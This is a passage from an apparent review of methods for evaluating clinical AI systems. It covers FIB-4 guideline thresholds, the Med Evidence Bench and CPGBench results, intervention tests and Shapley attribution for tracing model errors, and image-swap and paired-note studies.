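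The evaluator also has to check the FIB-4 cut-offs. ACP (2025), a publication of the American College of Physicians, summarises a diabetes consensus report that uses 1.3 and 2.67. The *EASL–EASD–EASO Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2024), a joint guideline from three European medical associations, use the same values but raise the lower one to 2.0 for people over 65. Brunk (2026), in *AGA updates MASLD care pathway*, reports that the March 2026 pathway of the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) makes a similar exception, starting at age 65.

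The exception exists because the FIB-4 formula multiplies by age. With an AST and ALT of 25 and a platelet count of 220, a 40-year-old scores 0.91 and a 70-year-old scores 1.59. A model that applied the 1.3 cut-off to both would send the older patient for further tests solely because of age. The score is also unreliable in people under 35, so a low score in a 25-year-old is not very reassuring.

A model that looks up the rule can still find the wrong one. *Epidemiology and diagnostic of MASLD in Latin America*, a 2026 review, gives the European lower cut-off as 0.89. A model that relied on this review would wrongly call a score of 1.0 indeterminate and could cite the review in support. An evaluator who checked only whether the citation existed would miss the error, so evaluators need to check the guideline itself.

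New editions of guidelines also cause problems because they can circulate before they are published in full. European experts presented updated guidance at a 2026 congress before publishing the full version. EMJ's *Beyond Diagnosis Towards Treatment Effect* (2026) adapted a figure from the presentation, added a test, and treated one of the original thresholds as a typographical error. A model that followed this version would be using guidance that was both provisional and altered. Before evaluating the model, the evaluator should decide which edition to use as the standard and record its date.

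A model can apply a rule correctly and still be wrong about the patient. EMJ's *FIB-4 Score Reliability Questioned in Liver Screening* describes a study of 1,285 people in Belgian and Dutch primary care. Among those aged 65 or younger, elastography (a scan that measures liver stiffness) did not confirm at least 81.6% of the referrals prompted by the rule to refer anyone with a FIB-4 score of 1.3 or higher.

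The rule also misses some people. *Repeat fibrosis screening more than halves missed cases in type 2 diabetes*, an AGA summary of a study, reports that nine patients classed as low-risk by the AGA pathway had significant fibrosis on a more accurate scan. Evaluators therefore need to choose between comparing a model's answer with the guideline's category, which tests whether it applied the rule correctly, and comparing it with the scan, which tests whether it was right about the liver. A table model trained on scan results could do worse against the guideline's category but better against the scan.

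### Med Evidence Bench

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, scored several steps of guideline use separately. Their test, Med Evidence Bench, has 1,536 items at three levels, all in Chinese:

- 319 multiple-choice questions ask what a named guideline recommends.
- 852 standardised cases state the clinical question and supply the values needed to answer it.
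- 365 real cases present a complete laboratory report with little background, and the model has to work out what the problem is. One of the published examples involves FIB-4.

Physicians divided each expected answer into separate criteria and linked every medical claim to a passage in a specific version of a guideline or other source. An LLM judge then checked each answer against the criteria. The main score is the share of available points a model earned, but an answer with any listed safety-critical error gets no points. If a model earned 6 out of 10 points on each of two cases but made such an error in one, its score would be 6/20, or 0.30.

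Eight general models and two medical language-model tools, OpenEvidence and Baichuan-M4, scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on the guideline questions, with seven questions separating the best from the worst. Their scores fell to between 0.292 and 0.658 on standardised cases and between 0.182 and 0.447 on real ones.

| | Standardised cases | Real laboratory cases |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 (medical) | 0.658 (1st) | 0.374 (2nd) |
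| OpenEvidence (medical) | 0.363 (7th) | 0.447 (1st) |
| Kimi-K3 | 0.442 (4th) | 0.345 (3rd) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.374 (6th) | 0.313 (5th) |

The models probably did worse on the cases than on the guideline questions partly because they know the guidelines but can't use them. The formats also differ, since a multiple-choice question needs one correct selection and a case requires a written answer that covers several points. The guideline questions also named the guideline, so they didn't test whether a model could choose the right one.

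#### Scores at each step

For the real cases, Zhao and colleagues also reported a score for each step. These scores don't deduct points for critical errors, which appear in a separate row.

| Step | Mean of ten systems | Range | Where the medical tools stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify relevant information | 0.770 | 0.583–0.880 | Baichuan-M4 lowest |
| Calculate | 0.392 | 0.191–0.624 | OpenEvidence highest |
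| Match the case to evidence | 0.165 | 0.090–0.344 | Baichuan-M4 highest |
| Apply the evidence | 0.366 | 0.207–0.702 | OpenEvidence highest |
| Recommend | 0.160 | 0.082–0.246 | Baichuan-M4 lowest |
| Avoid critical errors | 0.955 | 0.926–0.982 | Neither singled out |

The models may have scored low for matching evidence even when they chose the right rule. To meet the matching criteria, an answer had to state the rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement, but the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A model could calculate FIB-4, apply the right cut-off and still lose the points for not naming a guideline. Every system scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it, which suggests that this happened often. Naming the source helps a doctor check the answer, but it should be scored separately.

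The calculation score also combines several abilities, because a model had to recognise that it could calculate an index, get the number right and interpret it against the thresholds. The mean of 0.392 could therefore reflect bad arithmetic or models that never attempted the calculation. A developer would need to know which, since a calculator would fix the arithmetic only if the model used it.

The score of 0.955 for avoiding critical errors shows that the models rarely made the specific errors listed for each case, but it doesn't show that their advice was safe. The list of critical errors includes omitting a required calculation, yet the models lost about 61% of the calculation points and under 5% of the penalty points, so most missed calculations evidently didn't count as critical.

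#### How far to trust the differences

Three senior physicians checked the LLM judge's marking on 159 of the real cases. Overall, the judge agreed well with their majority vote (kappa 0.86). The physicians agreed least with each other about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly. Zhao and colleagues compared each physician with a reference based on the other two, and kappa was 0.48 to 0.69 for this step, against 0.77 to 0.84 across all steps.

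OpenEvidence had its clearest lead at this step, scoring 0.702 against an average of 0.366. Random disagreement between physicians is unlikely to explain such a large gap. However, all the answers in the physicians' check came from one general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the check can't show whether the judge marked OpenEvidence's answers just as accurately.

Longer answers also scored higher. When the researchers asked two general models for shorter and longer answers, scores rose by about 0.058 for each additional 1,000 characters. OpenEvidence's answers to the real cases averaged 2,178 characters and Baichuan-M4's 1,467. Adjusting for length left the ranking unchanged but reduced OpenEvidence's lead over Baichuan-M4 from 0.073 to 0.039. The adjustment is approximate because the researchers applied a rate measured on two models to all ten.

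OpenEvidence may also have been at a disadvantage because most of the sources were Chinese, and an answer based on an equivalent international guideline might not have received credit. The researchers accessed OpenEvidence through its website and most of the other systems through programming interfaces, and they ran each item only once. They didn't test physicians, so it's unclear how 0.447 compares with what a clinician would score given the same instructions.

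### CPGBench: detecting and following recommendations

*A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) covers far more guidelines in less detail. Its test, CPGBench, contains 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. For each one, a language model wrote a conversation in which a simulated clinician applies the recommendation to a patient.

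The researchers used each conversation in two ways. In the detection task, the tested model read the whole conversation and had to identify the recommendation and name the guideline it came from. In the adherence task, the conversation stopped just before the clinician applied the recommendation, and the tested model wrote the next reply. GPT-4o then judged whether the reply included the recommendation.

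| | Detected the recommendation | Named the guideline | Followed the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 71.1% | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.8% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| Huatuo-o1-7B (medical) | 77.3% | 3.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

These are six of the eight models tested, and all eight are now old. The two medical models show no consistent advantage. Baichuan-M2 followed recommendations slightly more often than the similarly sized Qwen3-32B, but Huatuo-o1 did worse than Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model that followed 37.3% of the recommendations.

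Tan and colleagues describe the difference between detection and adherence as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. But a model that had never encountered a guideline could still detect the recommendation, because the clinician states it in the conversation. Some of the failures to follow recommendations may therefore come from missing knowledge. To separate these from failures to apply knowledge, the researchers could ask the model about each recommendation directly, without the conversation, and compare its answers with its replies to patients.

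A reply can also be reasonable without including the chosen recommendation, for example if the model first asks the patient another question or follows a newer edition of the guideline. Tan and colleagues excluded guidelines marked as archived but kept many documents with no stated status, so some recommendations may be out of date.

Partial answers make the results even less certain. Human raters who checked a sample of the adherence judgments considered about 44% of the replies partly adherent. GPT-4o had to classify each reply as adherent or not, and it classified 43% of the partly adherent ones as adherent. The reported kappa of 0.70 between GPT-4o and the raters excludes these replies, so it measures agreement only on the clearer cases. In one lenient judgment, GPT-4o counted a general mention of immunotherapy as following a recommendation for a specific drug, tebentafusp.

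Models were slightly less likely to follow the 6,632 recommendations where a mistake could quickly cause severe harm. GPT-5's adherence fell from 63.2% to 61.3% and Llama3-8B's from 21.8% to 16.7%, although both detected these recommendations more often than the others. Even GPT-5, the best model, followed only about three in five of the most urgent recommendations, which is a serious weakness even if the judge missed some good replies.

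### When guidelines conflict

Guidelines on the same disease can give different advice for the same patient. The AGA pathway sends everyone at or above its lower FIB-4 cut-off for a second test, usually elastography. Other current guidelines allow different steps:

| Patient | AGA pathway, 2026 | Another guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, type 2 diabetes, FIB-4 of 2.86 | Elastography first | Diabetes consensus report: can go straight to a specialist |
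| Aged 50, type 2 diabetes, FIB-4 of 1.8 | Elastography | European: elastography, or up to a year of intensified treatment and then a repeat FIB-4 |
| Aged exactly 65, type 2 diabetes, FIB-4 of 1.6 | Low risk | European: indeterminate, because the higher cut-off starts after 65 |

If the answer key came from the AGA pathway, a model that recommended treatment and a repeat FIB-4 for the second patient would lose marks for advice that the European guideline permits. An evaluator can prevent this by naming the country and guideline in the prompt. If the prompt doesn't name a guideline, the fairest approach is to accept any answer that correctly follows a current guideline suited to the patient, and to record which guideline the model used.

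The cut-offs can also vary by population. *Close association between non-alcoholic fatty liver disease and ossification*, a study of Japanese patients, used proposed cut-offs of 1.24 and 1.96 for people in their fifties. With these cut-offs, the 60-year-old whose age the model misread as 50 would still be classed as high-risk, with a score of 2.38. The choice of guideline therefore affects which extraction errors change the final category.

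These disagreements are common in liver medicine. A group led by Younossi (2025) compared 61 guidance documents on 145 points and held four rounds of voting on points where fewer than half of the documents agreed. More than 90% of the experts supported every final statement. According to MDedge's *MASH global consensus recommendations address guideline discordance*, they endorsed FIB-4, followed by elastography or another test for patients above the FIB-4 threshold. But in *MASLD Testing in 2026 and Beyond*, Kanwal (May 2026), lead author of the AGA pathway, still listed consistent cut-offs among the problems to solve.

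A model's training may influence which country's guidance it uses by default. In CPGBench, GPT-5 named the source guideline more often than the DeepSeek and Qwen models for most regions, but not for mainland China. This is only indirect evidence, because a model can name a guideline without following it. Evaluators could test this by giving a model the same case set in two countries and checking whether its advice changes where the guidelines differ.

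### When departing from a guideline is right

An exception is part of the guideline, such as the higher FIB-4 cut-off for older people. A departure goes against the guideline's advice for a reason it doesn't cover, and doctors sometimes have good reasons to do this. The European liver guideline assumes that every test and treatment is available and tells users to adapt its recommendations to local rules and resources. It also grades its recommendations, so going against a weak one needs less justification than going against a strong one.

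Suppose the 60-year-old with a FIB-4 of 2.86 has acute viral hepatitis. The infection may have raised the AST, so a doctor might treat the infection and repeat the blood test before looking for long-term scarring. A model that recommended a repeat test for this reason would deserve credit, but one that recommended it because it left the square root out of the FIB-4 formula would not.

Raters can distinguish a justified departure from a guideline from a mistake by checking whether the answer states the usual rule, gives a reason based on the patient's record and proposes a safe alternative. If the answer cites hepatitis as the reason but the record doesn't mention it, the reason is a hallucination and the departure isn't justified. If the record does mention hepatitis, an evaluator could test whether it influenced the recommendation by removing it from the record and seeing whether the model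 returns to the usual rule.

Test sets that reward only agreement with a guideline will penalise justified departures from it, and may favour rigid use of rules, which GPT-4.1 identified as a common cause of failure in LiveMedBench. Raters should therefore record justified departures separately from errors. Test sets should also include some cases in which following the usual rule would be wrong, because otherwise a model that always follows the rule will score perfectly.

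### Systems with a rule built in

Some specialised systems avoid several of these errors because their developers programmed the rule into them. A FIB-4 calculator always includes the square root and gives the same answer for the same values. It can also help with the first step if it runs automatically. Kanwal summarises a randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes in which software calculated liver scores automatically. In the automated group, 56 of 533 patients went on to have elastography, compared with 5 of 528 in the control group. The scans found marked stiffness in 11 patients in the automated group and 1 in the control group. But a correct score doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, and only about a third of the patients in the automated group who were supposed to have a scan had one.

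A calculator also repeats its mistakes consistently. If the developers of a FIB-4 calculator omitted the age exception, it would misclassify every patient over 65 with a score between 1.3 and 2.0. Correcting a programmed rule once, however, fixes it for every later patient. Someone still has to notice that the guideline has changed, so a calculator should state which version of the guideline it uses. The manual for Evidencio's FIB-4 calculator, for instance, has sections on the algorithm's versions and its cut-offs.

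Programmed rules can also be wrong from the start. The MedCalc-Bench audit checked all 55 of the test's calculators against their clinical sources and found errors in the code. The evaluator should therefore test a built-in rule on values just below and above each cut-off, and on patients aged 64, 65 and 66.

Wrong inputs are another risk. Laboratories may report the same platelet count as 180 billion per litre or 180,000 per microlitre. If someone enters 180,000 into a calculator that takes billions per litre, FIB-4 falls from 2.86 to 0.003, and a calculator that doesn't check for implausible values will report a low risk. A language model might detect that the count is impossible, or it might convert the units wrongly.

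A comparison can be unfair if researchers type the correct age and blood results into a calculator but give a language model the full medical record. The researchers have then recognised and extracted the relevant information for the calculator, while the language model has to do both itself. A fairer comparison would test the language model once with the typed values and once with the record, and would count any mistakes that clinicians make when they enter values from the same record into the calculator.

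## Tracing an error to its cause

A category such as "omission" describes an error but doesn't explain it. Attributing an error to a cause requires an intervention test, in which the evaluator changes one input or component, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the error disappears. If the model in the lung-nodule example stops recommending a scan once the prompt states the correct size, it had probably misread the size. If it still recommends the scan, something else is causing the error.

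Experts can't reliably identify the cause of an error just by looking at the wrong answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked two radiologists to sort 22 model answers about chest X-rays, 21 of them wrong, by likely cause. The radiologists chose the same cause for only seven (kappa 0.08). They agreed far more often about what X-rays showed, giving the same answer on 81% of the 200 they read themselves.

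### Six intervention tests

| Test | What a telling result suggests | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same query | The error comes and goes: chance variation | A few runs may all repeat the same mistake |
| Withhold or swap the image | The answer never changes: the model did not use the image | Two images may deserve the same answer |
| Supply the correct findings | The error disappears: misperception | The wording may hint at the diagnosis |
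| Supply the correct rule | The error disappears: a missing or unused rule | The prompt also reveals that a rule is needed |
| Change the prompt or retrieved text | The error disappears: confusing wording or a misleading passage | The model may only have become less ready to say yes |
| Replace the underlying model | The error disappears: a weakness of the old model | Two models differ in many ways |

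Repeating the query comes first because it provides a baseline for the other tests. Some errors from a single run will be due to chance. If an evaluator collects 100 errors and 10 disappear when the queries are repeated, an intervention that corrects 50 has corrected only about 40 more than repetition alone would. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 scoping review, uses "reliability" for consistent output and "robustness" for performance that is maintained when the input changes. Repeating the query measures reliability, while most of the other tests change the input.

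Evaluators should also test each intervention on the cases the model got right, because a change can make a right answer wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models*, gave three general models the written findings from radiologists' reports on 301 patients with liver, lung or breast disease. When they added the main complaint to the lung cases, GPT-4o's correct diagnoses fell from 68 to 64 of 92. At least four right answers therefore became wrong, which an evaluator who retested only the errors would have missed.

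The same study shows that models can make errors after the image-reading stage. Given the radiologists' findings but no images, the models named the wrong disease in 22 to 36% of cases, depending on the organ, the model and how much clinical information it received. Some of these errors may have been unavoidable, since the radiologists' reports were wrong for 19% of the liver patients and 13% of the lung patients. The researchers didn't test the models on the images alone, so the study can't show how many errors correct findings would prevent.

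In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 blood-cancer cases in which the model had to request each test result. Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate (a correlation of 0.69), and they conclude that the main limitation is a failure to seek information, not a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, because a better model may both request more and reason better about what it receives. A direct test would be to give every model all the results at the start and count how many errors disappeared.

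Supplying the correct rule works best in small steps. If a model puts a patient in the wrong FIB-4 category, the evaluator can first add a reminder that a liver score may apply, then the formula, then the cut-offs. If the reminder alone corrects the answer, the model could already recall and apply the rule but did not do so unprompted. If the error remains after all three additions, supplying the calculated score shows whether arithmetic was the problem.

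Changing the prompt can reveal errors that have little to do with the patient. Gu (2025), an early version of a study that *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, stress-tested leading models on medical benchmarks and found that they could often guess the right answer without key inputs, yet slight changes to the prompt could confuse them. Retrieval is a suspected cause of errors in tools that retrieve medical literature, so an evaluator can also keep the question the same and replace the retrieved passage.

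Replacing the underlying model is the least precise way to trace an error, because two models may differ in size, training data and much else. It is most informative when one model is a medical version of the other, as in an example below.

### Errors with more than one cause

Suppose a general model makes 100 errors on lung-nodule cases. Supplying the correct findings repairs 50 of them, supplying the correct rule repairs 30, and supplying both repairs 90. Separately, the two changes repair at most 80 errors, so at least 10 needed both. In those cases, the model misread the scan and would have applied the wrong rule even to the right findings.

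The credit due to each change depends on which comes first:

| Order | Credit to findings | Credit to rule |
|---|---|---|
| Findings first | 50 | 90 − 50 = 40 |
| Rule first | 90 − 30 = 60 | 30 |
| Average | 55 | 35 |

The average over all possible orders is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. If v stands for the number of errors repaired, the credit for findings is

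½ [v(findings) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(rule)] = ½ (50 − 0) + ½ (90 − 30) = 55

The remaining 10 errors have some other cause, such as a faulty reference answer or a mistake in the arithmetic.

The calculation can also include the baseline from repeating the query. If 10 of the 100 errors disappear when the same query is run again, v(neither) is 10 instead of 0. Then 50 errors are attributed to the findings, 30 to the rule and 10 to chance, and 10 remain unexplained.

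Shapley values divide credit between the two changes, but they don't show how many errors had two causes. The totals allow for anywhere from 0 to 30 of the 100 errors to be fixed by either change alone. If there are none, 10 errors need both changes, and if there are 30, then 40 errors need both. The Shapley values are 55 and 35 in either case, so the evaluator should record the result of each test for every error. A developer who can make only one change should compare the number of errors each fixes alone, 50 and 30, because the Shapley values also include each change's effect when the other is already in place.

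### Swapping, removing and masking chest X-rays

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether models use the image at all. They put 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray showed a given finding, to eight systems with openly available weights. Three general models and two medical language models received both the X-ray and the question. Two more language models received only the question, to show how well a model could do without an image. The last system, a task-specific classifier built on an image encoder called RAD-DINO, received only the X-ray.

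In the main test, the researchers kept the question but substituted another patient's X-ray, with either the same label for the finding being asked about or the opposite one. A system that reads the image well should usually keep its answer after a same-label swap and change it after an opposite-label swap. The table shows how many of each system's originally correct answers changed.

| System | Accuracy | Changed after same-label swap | Changed after opposite-label swap | Difference |
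|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier | 72.2% | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B (general) | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (general) | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B (medical) | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 47.9% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B (general) | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |

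The classifier's accuracy covers only the 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, and Gemma's difference covers only the questions it answered after both swaps.

LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question, and the swap test showed that changing the image made no difference. Its false positives therefore did not come from mistaking harmless shadows for disease, though a rater who saw only those errors would code them as over-detection and might suspect that cause. Improving the model's image reading would not help until its answers depended on the image.

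MedGemma-27B-text outscored two systems that had the X-ray, although it did not have the X-ray itself. On the 452 questions for which the finding was always present, and yes was therefore always correct, it was right 91.8% of the time because it usually answered yes. On the questions whose answers depended on the X-ray, its balanced accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 63.4% for Gemma.

The four systems that used the image kept about half of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap. A model may keep its answer because it ignored the new X-ray or because it misread it, so this doesn't mean that they ignored the image half the time. The difference in the last column equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the substitute X-rays. For these systems, the swap test therefore mainly confirms that they read X-rays poorly. It is more useful for identifying systems such as LLaVA-Med and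 Mistral, whose answers don't follow the image.

Withholding the image is easier but can be misleading. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, Gemma, Qwen and the smaller MedGemma answered no whenever they responded to a question about a finding, so their accuracy depended only on how many of the correct answers were no. A small drop in accuracy after removing the image can therefore mean that the model's default answer is often correct on that test, even if the model normally uses the image.

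The researchers also placed a black rectangle over the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 17.5 to 33.5% of the correct answers from Gemma, Qwen and the smaller MedGemma. Covering an area of the same size in a comparable position elsewhere changed 9.6 to 15.3%, so some of the effect came from the rectangle itself. The classifier's answers followed the label most closely in the swap test, but covering the marked region changed only 6.3% of them. The classifier may have relied on evidence elsewhere in the image, including cues that are not signs of the disease.

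The radiologists' results are a reason to be cautious about that explanation. When two radiologists read masked X-rays, one changed 38.4% of their correct answers and the other only 13.3%, so a person can often recognise a finding without the marked region. The marks were also imperfect, since one radiologist judged that only 58 of 120 marked boxes covered the main location of the finding, and another judged that only 47 did.

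On 200 unaltered X-rays, half with the finding and half without, the two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%. On a second set of 80 X-rays that all showed the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering yes every time, while the radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. A test using only X-rays that show the finding would therefore have ranked a model that gives the same answer whatever the image shows above every radiologist.

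### Two notes that differ by one sentence

Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, made a similar comparison with text. They used pairs of clinical notes that differed in one sentence, which was wrong in one note and right in the other. For instance, the faulty note might give *Streptococcus pneumoniae* as the cause of an infection where the correct one gives *Haemophilus influenzae*. Fifteen models, five of them medical, classified each note separately as correct or faulty.

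A model gets a pair right only if it flags the faulty note and not the correct one. Tossing a coin for each note would succeed on 25% of pairs. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than that on average across four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese, and the best, Qwen 3-32B, got 28.0% of pairs right. Most of the models tended to flag both notes. On a balanced test, flagging every note gives a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67 but gets no pairs right.

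The models also had to quote the evidence for each verdict. On one English test set, the researchers examined the pairs in which a model flagged both notes as faulty. On average, the model quoted the wrong sentence from the faulty note in 70% of these pairs, although a randomly chosen sentence would have matched about 13% of the time. In 38% of the pairs, it quoted the relevant sentence from both notes.

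Zhang and Beheshti conclude that models can find the relevant text but can't judge whether it is correct. The quotations give some support for this, but the altered sentence often names a diagnosis or a microbe, which a model might quote from any note, as the researchers acknowledge. They could test their explanation by pointing out the relevant sentence and asking only whether it is correct. If the models did no better, the weakness would probably be judgement.

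The low scores also exaggerate how poorly the models distinguish the notes. Qwen 3-32B got both verdicts right in 28% of pairs. It must have got both wrong in only about 7%, because the difference between the two shares equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 69.4% + 51.4% − 100%, or about 21%. So when it gave the two notes different verdicts, it was right about four times in five. Its main problem was giving both notes the same verdict. Showing the notes side by side and asking which contains the error might produce much better results.

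Changing the prompt had a similar effect to moving a classifier's operating point. The researchers told the models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. On at least one test set, seven models went from flagging too many notes to flagging too few, but at least 13 of the 15 still scored below 25%.

The study also compared general models with medical versions of similar size. The medical version did better in four of five comparisons, so medical training seems to have helped. The general model Gemma 3-27B got 10.2% of pairs right, while MedGemma 27B got 23.1%. But part of that gain came from flagging fewer notes. Sensitivity fell from 85.2% to 61.2% while specificity rose from 21.0% to 56.0%, so balanced accuracy improved only from 53.1% to 58.6%.

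All 15 models were fairly small and had open weights. On one English test set, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini got 42.3% of pairs right, compared with 24.3% for the best of the 15. Larger current models may do better still.

### LIME, SHAP and heat maps

Evaluators often study task-specific classifiers and table models using feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

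LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) creates many slightly altered copies of one patient's input and records the model's output for each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies most like the original. If creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, has a large coefficient, changing the creatinine value had a large effect on the model's predictions for patients similar to this one.

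SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies the averaging method from the nodule example to the features of one patient. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of kidney injury for an average patient, 50% given only this patient's creatinine, 40% given only the patient's age, and 80% given both. Creatinine adds 20 points on its own and 40 when age is already included, so its credit is the average, 30 points. Age adds 10 points on its own and 30 when creatinine is already included, so its credit is 20 points. The two credits add up to the full rise from 30% to 80%.

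To calculate a prediction "without" a feature, SHAP usually replaces its value with values from other patients. This can produce combinations that rarely or never occur, such as a newborn's weight with an adult's blood pressure, and the model's output for those may mean very little. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026) note in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* that different attribution methods often rank the same model's features differently.

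An image heat map colours the regions that most influenced the score. Some methods calculate this influence from the model's internal values, and others cover one patch of the image at a time and measure how the score changes. A heat map shows where the influential pixels are but not what the model identified them as. When Harrison.Rad 1.5 misidentified an apple as a breast implant, the heat map correctly centred on the apple.

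### Shortcuts and the chest drain

The classic example of a shortcut involves pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung and can make it collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. A classifier trained on such images may learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. It will then do well on patients already diagnosed and badly on those who still need a diagnosis.

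Subgroup testing can reveal the problem. Suppose a test set contains 100 patients with a pneumothorax:

| Patients with a pneumothorax | Number | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain visible | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| No drain | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 84 | 84% |

The overall sensitivity of 84% hides the failure on patients without a drain. But this failure doesn't prove that the classifier uses the drain, because doctors may leave small pneumothoraces undrained, and small ones are harder to see. To test this, an evaluator could digitally erase the drain from some X-rays and add one to X-rays of healthy patients. If the scores fell in the first group and rose in the second, the drain would be influencing the classifier.

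Neither a heat map nor a simple image swap would show whether the classifier used the drain or the trapped air. The two are usually close together, so a heat map might highlight the same area in either case. Swapping in an X-ray without a pneumothorax would normally remove the drain too. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own swaps, which matched X-rays on the finding in question but not on medical devices or other abnormalities.

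Subgroup results can be just as hard to interpret in real data. In that study, the opposite-label swap changed 72.2% of the classifier's correct answers for patients under 50, but only 53.1% for those aged 70 or over. The classifier evidently followed the label less closely in older patients. It may have learned a cue that is less reliable at that age, or older patients may have more abnormalities that make their X-rays harder to read.

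### Kidney injury: SHAP features and stated features

Dasula and colleagues compared the features that influenced a table model's predictions with those that a language model ranked as important. The table model, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on 8,000 hospital admissions to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They gave the language model, the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 7B, the same kind of data in words for 300 other admissions and asked it to make a prediction and rank the five most important features.

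The researchers tested two kinds of help. One was a list of XGBoost's top five SHAP features for the patient, and the other was four example patients with the correct answers.

| Information given to Qwen | Correct predictions | Top stated feature matched XGBoost's |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's data only | 49.0% | 2.3% |
| Data and SHAP features | 52.0% | 37.7% |
| Data and examples | 68.3% | 1.0% |
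| Data, SHAP features and examples | 75.3% | 82.0% |

XGBoost was right 82.3% of the time. Adding both the examples and the SHAP features raised Qwen's accuracy by 26.3 percentage points. The Shapley values for this gain are ½ (19.3 + 23.3) = 21.3 points for the examples and ½ (3.0 + 7.0) = 5.0 points for the SHAP features.

The SHAP features changed Qwen's explanations much more than its predictions. The published scores imply that, with only the patient's data, Qwen predicted no kidney injury for all 300 admissions. It still ranked five features each time. When the researchers added the SHAP features, it predicted an injury for only 13 admissions, 11 of them correctly. But its explanations now almost always matched XGBoost's on whether a shared feature raised or lowered the risk. Dasula and colleagues call this "shallow adoption" because the model copied the supplied reasons without changing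 most of its predictions.

The examples, by contrast, raised accuracy by 19.3 points but left the match with XGBoost's top feature close to zero. Disagreement with XGBoost about the top feature is therefore not an error in itself. Two models can make the same correct prediction from different features, especially when the features are closely related.

The two models' errors overlapped considerably. When Qwen had the examples but not the SHAP features, XGBoost alone was right for 51 admissions and Qwen alone for 9, while both were wrong for 44. Qwen matched XGBoost's accuracy when XGBoost was moderately confident but did much worse when XGBoost was highly confident. The researchers suggest that those high-confidence cases depended on patterns in the local data that Qwen had never seen. Giving Qwen more examples from the same hospital would test this explanation.

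Qwen 2.5 7B is small and old, but larger general models have also trailed table models. *REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 general models with six traditional ones on seven outcomes for intensive-care patients, using two datasets. Of the general models, only Gemini-2-Flash beat the best traditional model on any measure, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.854 against 0.847 for early admission to intensive care.

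On the older dataset, the best AUCs for predicting death in hospital were 0.91 for a traditional model and 0.87 for a general one. For readmission within 30 days, they were 0.73 and 0.52. The traditional models were trained on 6,600 patients, whereas the general models received no examples in the main comparison. The gap may therefore be due to access to local data as much as the type of model.

Thirteen of the 15 general models had an AUC below 0.5 for readmission, so they tended to give higher risks to patients who were not readmitted. In this dataset, 27% of patients died in hospital and so could not be readmitted. If the researchers kept those patients in the readmission task, a model that gave the highest risk to the sickest patients would have ranked many of them wrongly. Repeating the test without the patients who died would show whether this explains the result.

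### Stated reasons and actual causes

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. An explanation can be medically sound without being faithful, as Qwen's copied SHAP features show. Gu also found that leading models produced convincing but flawed reasoning in the stress tests. Zafar and colleagues found that small models often kept the same answer when the image they were supposedly describing changed.

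A high reasoning score is not enough to show that a particular diagnosis is right. Braitsch and colleagues scored 1,008 reasoning traces from 17 models on a scale designed for clinical reasoning, and 91% reached the threshold for high quality. Across all 32 models, however, fewer than half of the diagnoses were fully correct in either the first or the last round of a case. The abstract describes the reasoning scores as "decorrelated" from accuracy, but the results report a correlation of 0.56 between models, so models with better reasoning scores tended to be more accurate.

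Reading the traces for mistakes explained few of the failures. The researchers found errors in only 89 of the 1,008 traces. The most common were stopping the search for information too early, settling on a diagnosis too soon, and anchoring. The paper calls these the dominant failure modes, but most traces had no labelled error. Some diagnoses lost marks only because they were not specific enough, which may not look like a mistake in the reasoning.

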